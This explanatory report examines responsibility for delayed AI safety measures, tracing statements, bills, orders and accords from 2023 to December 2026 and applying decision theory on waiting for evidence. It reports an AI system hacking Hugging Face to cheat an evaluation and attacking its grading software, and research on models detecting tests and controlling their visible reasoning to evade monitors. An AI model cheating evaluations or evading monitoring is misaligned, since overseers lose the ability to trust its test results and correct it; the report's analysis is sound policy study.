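# Responsibility for delay when leaders acknowledge catastrophic AI risk but do not act

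## What risks have AI leaders acknowledged, and what counts as delay?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. The harm could come from accidents, from misuse such as using AI to design a biological weapon, or from a system that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Researchers who study the last possibility use the term "alignment" for the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. Many of them worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because each round could leave people less time to find faults than the one before.

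The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly accepted since at least 2023 that catastrophic AI risk is serious, and some heads of government have joined them. Yet many of the safety measures that their statements seem to call for do not exist. A safety measure is any step meant to lower the risk, such as testing, safeguards, a postponed release, a training pause or a law. Delay here means postponing an available safety measure, either by decision or by letting time pass. Newspapers also use the word for slowing AI development itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put off training its next model in November 2026, but this report counts that as a safety measure, with drawbacks of its own, rather than as delay. Blame for delay depends first on what people knew, when they knew it and what they did next.

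### The record from 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. That October President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

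In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was clear to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day produce biological weapons that threatened millions, or misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. The company nonetheless asked lawmakers mainly for transparency, with developers required to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Its reason was that nobody could yet say what form the risks would take. By June 2026, he thought that reason no longer applied. "The risks are clearly here," he wrote, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed the cybersecurity world. He asked for rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed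 up the other three), and the government could block or reverse a release. Earlier that year, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he had already warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilization.

The US government had also taken a step by then. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that is on its face a cybersecurity measure, as Hickok (2026) observed in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The order also provided for voluntary government access to powerful models before release. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days with each model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump held back from signing that draft after industry pushback, and the order he signed allows 30 days.

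In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), and said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", finding secret information that it could use to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a darker account, in which a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded them. Some researchers object to calling this behavior "rogue", since people had set the goal. The choice of word matters little for the question of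 responsibility, because OpenAI had not asked for the attacks and did not prevent them.

Amodei named the incident as one of two things that had changed his mind when, on 12 September, he called for the whole industry to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, forecast that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than the one in July, might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

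1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

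Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei did not propose to halt training, and he still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Within hours, Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis backed the general direction.

In the week the House was due to recess until early November, a group of Democrats asked the Speaker to keep members in Washington until they had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which reporters called a "kill switch" bill, by unanimous consent, The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That procedure skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects,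 and Rand Paul, also a Republican, did. Two weeks later, another Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they reveal. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may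 advance. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Within days Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

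The second round of appeals came on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a brake on the most capable models. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the brake would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), which collected these appeals, reported that the eleven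 weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Anthropic had meanwhile acted alone, postponing the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

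Also on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a different approach, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI (Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", November 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026).

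### Degrees of acknowledgement

An acknowledged risk is one that a decision-maker has stated, signed or recorded as serious, so they can no longer plead ignorance. Someone who signs a one-sentence public statement, like the one from 2023, acknowledges the danger only in general terms. Signing doesn't commit them to a size, date or remedy, so they can later endorse almost any policy without contradicting themselves. Trump's signature on the accord is a similarly general acknowledgement. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor, but it doesn't quantify any of them.

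A leader who gives a probability commits to more, because listeners can ask what measures a risk of that size would justify. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, although that outcome is vague. Amodei has also resisted the idea that such a number is a fact about the world, writing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. That is a reasonable point about forecasting, but it makes Amodei's position harder, because anyone who believes careful choices can make the risk very small has accepted that careless or late ones can make it large.

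The botnet forecast of September 2026 was even more specific. It named a mechanism, a scale of damage and a period, from March to September 2027, so others can check it against events and ask what its author did in the meantime.

The strongest form of acknowledgment is a finding in an internal risk report, because it concerns a specific model, is based on specific tests and reaches people who can act on it. Anthropic has published a redacted risk report dated August 2026. If companies follow the accord, they would produce more such records, since auditors and internal teams would report to a board committee. Directors who receive those reports could hardly claim later that they had not been told about the risks.

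Two other documents from the autumn are harder to classify as acknowledgements. In its leaked stock market prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu summarised. Although a prospectus is a formal document, companies use it to list every risk their lawyers can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of what the directors believed. Basu also relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives received a warning without acknowledging it, and their knowledge would have to be shown from messages and minutes, whereas Amodei's is evident from his website.

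Some critics have dismissed the companies' warnings as a way to stir up excitement about their products, which may be true of some warnings. Leaders still cannot plead ignorance, because a leader who claimed never to have believed the warnings would be admitting to having misled the public.

### Who can act

A decision-maker is a person or body with the power to take or block a safety measure. Chief executives decide when training starts, how many people work on safety and when a model goes on sale. Anthropic changed all three in the autumn of 2026. Boards can dismiss a chief executive and demand information, and the accord calls for them to demand it more systematically.

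Legislators can bind every company in their jurisdiction at once and attach penalties. In the US Senate, a single member's objection can stop a bill from passing quickly, as Paul's did, but the majority's leaders can still schedule a debate and a vote. The lack of a law by December therefore cannot be blamed on one senator. In mid-September, Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers were divided on AI regulation even within their parties.

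Presidents and ministers can act without a new statute, within the limits of existing ones, but their successors can undo what they did, as Trump undid Biden's order. These powers can be considerable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gives it. Amodei's proposals of June and November would give a government body, or private testers under its supervision, a standing duty to examine models, backed by a power to block them.

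### Five things that people call inaction

Critics use the word "delay" both for a minister who postpones a bill and for a company that has done part of what it asks of others. This section distinguishes five kinds of conduct because they call for different justifications.

Deciding to wait means considering a measure and postponing it for a reason. By Amodei's account, Anthropic made such a decision when it preferred transparency to binding rules before 2026, with a rough idea that the wait would end once risks were definite enough for lawmakers to target. Burnham also decided to wait when he chose to put international principles before a domestic bill. His plan has a specific forum and year, which makes it easier to hold him to it.

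A legislature that never decides leaves far less of a record than one that does, because it can go into recess without voting on any safeguard and no member has to explain a position. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* cites a New York Times item reporting that by mid-September top House leaders agreed that AI risks were growing but disagreed about the response. If the House then left on schedule, its leaders' acknowledgement was on record without any decision about what to do.

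Leaders may justify waiting by saying that further study will help them understand the matter better. Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, citing the need for a better understanding of AI regulation, as Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. This reason carries some weight if someone is doing the study and will report by some date. Otherwise, the objection amounts to an ordinary decision to wait.

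The June executive order can fairly be described as taking a weaker step. Outsiders usually cannot see the stronger measure that a government considered and dropped, but Politico had published the draft order, so anyone can compare 90 days with 30. The accord was also a weaker step than Amodei's plan of two weeks earlier, though it improved on having no common commitment to outside audits. It leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) complained in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

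The last kind is acting while asking others to act, and Anthropic's conduct since September is the clearest case. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators and has postponed a training run, so it has done more than talk, but its own measures fall short of those it wants the law to require. Amodei suggested that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

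## When is it right to wait for more evidence?

Leaders who wait for more evidence may learn that a safety measure is unnecessary, or find a better one. But harm may happen in the meantime, and the measure may work less well when it comes. When Rand Paul blocked the "kill switch" bill, citing the need for a better understanding of AI regulation, he was counting on the benefits of waiting, but whether he was right also depends on the risks.

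### Information and irreversibility

Economists measure the benefit of waiting for evidence as the value of information, which is the amount by which a decision should improve, on average, if the decision-maker learns more first. Evidence has value in this sense only if some possible finding would change what the decision-maker does. If a government would pass the same law whatever a study found, waiting for even an excellent study would not improve its decision.

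In 1974 two economics papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more is an extra reason to avoid a step that cannot practically be undone. Arrow and Fisher were writing about economic development that might permanently damage the natural environment. Suppose that a dam would be worth 60 to a region, and that the valley it floods will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley is worth 50 on average, so building the dam looks better. But if the region waits until it knows the valley's worth, it can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting therefore yields 80 on average (ignoring the electricity lost in the meantime), which is 20 more than building at once. Henry argued that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose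 the irreversible option too often.

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". They accepted that the idea applies outside environmental economics, as *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes, and a later economist, Conrad, equated it with the expected value of information. But *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) shows mathematically that expecting to know more later is a reason to be more careful now, for every kind of new information, only under quite restrictive assumptions about what the decision-maker values. One reason is that someone who expects a good warning can sometimes reasonably take more risk in the meantime, because the warning will leave time to react.

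A catastrophe is irreversible, which is a reason to act early, but money spent on prevention often can't be recovered either, which is a reason to wait. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) includes both in one model of when to cut pollution, weighing the sunk costs of regulation against the sunk benefits of avoided damage. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the case for waiting in a 1994 book on investment, where they treated making an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome and flexible timing as equivalent to exercising a financial option. Committing uses up the option to wait, so, as *Metis AI* (2026) summarises their logic, justifying the commitment takes much more than a positive expected return.

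Whether it is right to wait depends on how fast we learn and how fast the danger develops. On climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says that waiting can be the best policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. It also reports that studies with realistic assumptions about the climate typically find that the irreversibility of the damage outweighs the case for waiting.

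Most AI safety measures are easier to undo than the harms they are meant to prevent. The two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026 were available again 19 days later, but nobody can recall stolen model weights or a pathogen designed with a model's help. Some safety measures are harder to reverse, though. A statute is harder to repeal than an order, and a company that spends a year's computing budget on safety work cannot recover the time.

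### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will eventually cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit. A safety measure costs 10 and removes 80% of the loss. Never acting has an expected cost of 100. Acting now has an expected cost of 30, which is the certain 10 for the measure plus a 10% chance of the remaining loss of 200.

The decision-maker could instead wait a year for a study that will show for certain whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the decision-maker saves the 10. If it is, it may strike before the study ends and cause the full loss of 1,000; otherwise the decision-maker adopts the measure a year late and bears 210, the measure's price plus the remaining loss. If the chance that a real danger strikes during the year (the interim hazard) is 20%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 210) = 36.8, so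 acting now is better. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumptions.

| Interim hazard | Study | Cost of the measure | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | perfect | 10 | 30 | 36.8 |
| 5% | perfect | 10 | 30 | 24.95 |
| 5% | misses a real danger half the time | 10 | 30 | 62.5 |
| 20% | perfect | 50 | 70 | 40 |

With a perfect study and a measure that costs 10, acting now and waiting break even at an interim hazard of about 11%. The figure is low because perfect knowledge is worth so little here. If the danger could not strike during the year, waiting would save 9 on average, because there is a nine-in-ten chance of not having to spend the 10. Each percentage point of hazard reduces that saving by 0.79.

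The figure of 62.5 assumes that the decision-maker rejects the measure after a clean result from the poor study, which would be a mistake. Even then, the probability that the danger is real is still about 5%, so a measure that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 800 has an expected benefit of about 40. The decision-maker should therefore adopt the measure whatever the study finds, and gains nothing by waiting a year for the result. At this level of hazard, waiting is better than acting only if the study misses no more than about one in fifteen real dangers.

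The conclusion reverses when the measure is expensive. If it costs 50, acting now has a 90% chance of wasting the 50, and waiting for a perfect study is better unless the interim hazard is above 60%.

All these figures depend on the measure working as well next year as it does today. At a 5% hazard, with a perfect study and the cheap measure, waiting loses its advantage if the measure would prevent 80% of the loss now but less than about 75% after a year's delay.

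Waiting for evidence is therefore justified when someone is doing a study that could change the decision, the result should arrive while the measure would still work, and the risk in the meantime is small compared with what acting now would waste. The example leaves out a good deal, including the special difficulties of very small probabilities, but it shows that a decision-maker who cites uncertainty has given only part of the argument for waiting.

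### The evidence dilemma in AI

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular expert review of AI's capabilities and risks. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described an "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances so suddenly that policymakers must weigh its benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or mitigation may become impossible. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warned that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. They did not recommend which error to prefer, because the governments had asked for a summary of the science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed the same dilemma in its advice on state policy.

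Some measures largely avoid the dilemma because they produce evidence themselves. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that anyone who wants evidence-based AI policy should first want rules that help people identify and study the risks. They listed 15 such regulatory goals and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to meet them. They also noted that calls for better evidence served to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it isn't a close match, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. It still suggests that a legislator who sincerely wants to wait for evidence should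 at least vote for rules that would produce it.

Producing evidence is not enough if it doesn't reach the people who must decide. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but a senator who reads them has to take them largely on trust. Even those who saw the redacted material could interpret much of it in several ways.

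### Will the answer come in time?

AI is advancing so fast that it is hard for any study to report in time. METR tracks how long a task a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. At that rate, by the time a year-long official inquiry reported on the models available at its start, new ones could handle tasks ten times as long.

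The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given length by about four months, so even an error in the favourable direction would add little time for a slow inquiry.

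A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not show how well AI performs on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert benchmark scores into task lengths on METR's scale. At a success rate of 80%, the converted estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, there is more time for study than METR's trend implies, at least for dangers that depend on long, messy projects. His findings are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because agents were already able to break into Hugging Face in July.

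Later evidence about AI risk may not be better, though the usual case for waiting assumes that it will be. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results on how easily a monitor can catch a model that misbehaves. The monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the first model's actions, the reasoning it writes out before acting, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected when it predicted the decline in May. According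 to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

A model that behaves well only when watched causes a study to miss a larger share of real dangers, and in the worked example missing one in fifteen was already too many. Weaker monitoring also makes the safety measure less effective, because monitoring is one of the main safeguards as well as a source of evidence. The trend could reverse if researchers found other ways to see what a model is doing. For now, it is a reason to collect evidence early and to be wary of late studies that find no danger.

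Nobody has measured the chance that harm will strike during the wait, and Amodei attached no probability to his botnet forecast. On the example's figures, anyone who thinks the danger, if real, has more than about a one-in-nine chance of striking within a year should adopt a cheap measure now, even if a perfect study is due at the end of that year.

Whether it is reasonable to wait therefore depends on the safety measure. Outside audits, incident reports and embedded evaluators are relatively cheap and supply the missing evidence, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to postpone them. A long halt to training is more like the measure that costs 50. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can reasonably wait for more evidence before imposing a halt, provided that the cheaper measures are in place and somebody is using them to gather that evidence.

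### The case for holding back

Amodei defends his own record with this kind of reasoning. The idea of a pause dates back at least to a 2023 open letter, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

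Amodei claims, in effect, that a pause in 2023 would have required large sacrifices and taught researchers almost nothing. This is plausible for technical alignment research, though Amodei heads a company that a pause would have hurt. But he also counts public deliberation among the good uses of extra time, and legislators could have deliberated in 2023 without any advanced models to study. They could also have trained inspectors and set security standards. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute that year, and by 2026 the institute had the staff and methods to detect the decline in monitoring.

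If models become worth studying only as they become dangerous, those who wait for informative models will also have little time to use what they learn. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, a government that starts drafting a law when the evidence becomes good could easily finish after the danger has arrived.

The risk of locking in poor rules is a stronger argument against early legislation than against early research. A detailed law written in 2023 would have been about chatbots and might have barely covered agents that break into other companies' systems. Once a law is in place, companies organize their compliance work around it, and the officials who enforce it gain an interest in keeping it. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving a law an expiry date or letting a regulator update the technical details. Executive orders carry less risk of lock-in because a successor can revoke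 them.

Slowing AI development also means forgoing some of its benefits. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that every year of slower technological progress is a vast loss, because an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. But he concluded that anyone who counts future people equally should put safety ahead of speed, because a catastrophe would forfeit all of those lives, whereas slower progress would forfeit only a tiny fraction of them. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying progress by more than ten million years.

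In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom set aside future generations and asked what would be best for people alive now. He compared them to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation when doing nothing is also dangerous. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of superintelligence killing everyone was below 97%. If medicine improved so little that superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

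Those figures compare launching now with never launching, which is not the choice most advocates of a slowdown have in mind. Bostrom therefore added to his model safety research that lowers the risk over time. For most of the values he tried, the best wait ranged from nothing to a few years. The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress soon makes the risk small and very slow progress leaves little to wait for. If people care less about benefits in the distant future, the best wait becomes longer, though this can reverse when life after superintelligence would be much better than life before it. Bostrom also suggested that it will often be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

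In this model, whether to wait depends on how much an extra year would improve safety. Bostrom cites a rule from Binder (2021) that the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. By Bostrom's count, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly three-quarters of 1% of the world's population. If those deaths are the only background risk, another year is worth waiting for as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about three-quarters of 1%, for instance from 80% to 80.7%. Amodei's extra year or two would easily exceed that threshold if it did what he expects. So Bostrom's argument supports a short slowdown for anybody who shares Amodei's view of what researchers could do with the time, even though it first reads like a case against any slowdown.

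When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he added a note stressing that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the effect on future generations, which anyone judging the best timeline overall would have to consider. The benefits he describes are also an objection only to measures that slow AI down, so they give no reason to postpone an audit that a company can undergo while it carries on working.

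### Repeated postponement

A decision-maker can have good reasons for every short wait and still wait far too long. Warren Quinn's "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990) illustrates this pattern with a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he may turn it up by one step, too small for him to feel, and receive $10,000 each time. He can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, but eventually he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start.

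The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has used the puzzle to explain procrastination. Putting off a task for one day usually does little harm, so it is hard to identify any day on which the choice to delay was plainly wrong, even when the delays together lead to a plainly bad result. She has made a similar argument about environmental damage, that a group can ruin what it values in small steps even when all its members want the same thing.

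The worked example shows the same pattern when risk replaces pain. Suppose that a danger, if real, has a 2% chance of striking in any quarter, and that a perfect study is due next quarter. Waiting for the study has an expected loss of 22.6, against 30 for acting now, so the decision-maker waits. When the study overruns, the same calculation favours waiting again by a similar margin. After three years without a catastrophe, the probability that the danger is real has fallen to about 8%, because the quiet years are weak evidence against it. Waiting one more quarter still has the lower expected loss, at 18 against 26 for acting.

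If the danger was real, however, it had about a 21.5% chance of striking during those three years. Judged from the start, waiting three years for the same answer had an expected loss of 38, so acting at once would have been better. The advantage of waiting was gone after about 18 months. The decision-maker did the arithmetic correctly each quarter but assumed that the study would arrive on time, and never learned from its repeated delays.

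US legislation on catastrophic AI risk has followed a similar course. Congress went three and a half years after the extinction statement of May 2023 without passing a federal law on the subject. Nobody announced a plan to wait that long. The delay built up through a series of recesses, objections and requests for more understanding, some of them reasonable at the time.

Quinn's solution was that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point before he begins and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. A legislature or a board could do the same by setting a review date or a trigger when it first postpones a measure. If it has set neither, it can at least ask anyone who wants to wait another quarter why the evidence will arrive this time when it did not in earlier quarters.

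## How much evidence, and how large a chance of catastrophe, should be required before acting?

Decision-makers who promise to act once the evidence is good enough commit themselves to very little unless they say how good it must be. When they call a risk "unproven", they may mean that the evidence for it is too weak to trust, or they may accept the evidence but think the chance of a catastrophe is too small to justify a proposed measure. Research can strengthen weak evidence, but it cannot settle how large a chance of disaster a society should accept, because that depends partly on what people value and on who would bear the harm.

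### The precautionary principle

Governments faced this problem with pollution long before AI. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the best-known version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules about protecting people from serious harm before the science is certain. It demands fairly little. A government that follows it cannot refuse a measure merely because scientists are unsure, but it can refuse one that costs too much or addresses a threat it considers minor. Principle 15 also leaves open how much evidence turns a worry into a "threat". If the rule applied to AI, a minister could not reject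 outside audits just because nobody has proved that AI will cause a catastrophe, but could still argue that audits were a poor use of money.

Legal scholars call rules like this weak versions of the precautionary principle. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that strong versions also cover threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. Under a strong rule for AI, a company could not train or release a model until it had shown the model was safe.

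Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who blocks a new drug until its maker proves it safe leaves patients exposed to the disease. A halt to AI development could likewise lead to deaths that AI-assisted medicine would have prevented, or leave a less careful developer in the lead. A rule that requires proof of safety before any step would therefore forbid both a government halt and continued development by the companies.

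Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defended the strong version of the principle as a rule that puts the burden of establishing safety on firms, which must research the risks of what they sell. Read this way, the rule applies to the firm that creates a risk and not to every government decision, so it need not forbid everything at once. Asking the firm for the research is also sensible, since it knows the product best and profits from it. But a regulator would still have to decide how much proof to accept, and no AI company could currently prove that a very capable model will never cause a catastrophe.

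In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face an unacceptable outcome if they reject that option. In such cases he recommends "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner borrowed these conditions from John Rawls and added that the feared outcome must be realistic. For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the benefits lost to a long halt, though much less about a release that comes two months late.

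Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers Sunstein with a requirement of proportionality. Steel would reject any precaution that the principle would forbid because of its side effects, judged by the same standard of evidence as the original threat. Among the remaining precautions, he would choose the least costly one that is effective. Outside audits of AI models pass the first test easily, because nobody has a plausible account of how an audit could kill millions of people. An indefinite halt in one country might fail it, if the evidence that the halt would give a reckless rival the lead were as good as the evidence for the danger it was meant to prevent. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to some precautions but not to others.

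### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general, who could have held the developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut their models down.

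When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected, among other things, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

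Newsom's objection about model size has little to do with proof. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to extend the bill to cover them, or to pass it and add them later. His demand for evidence is a more serious objection, but he never said what evidence would be enough. A governor who will not wait for a catastrophe has to accept weaker evidence, such as dangerous results in laboratory tests or an incident that did little damage.

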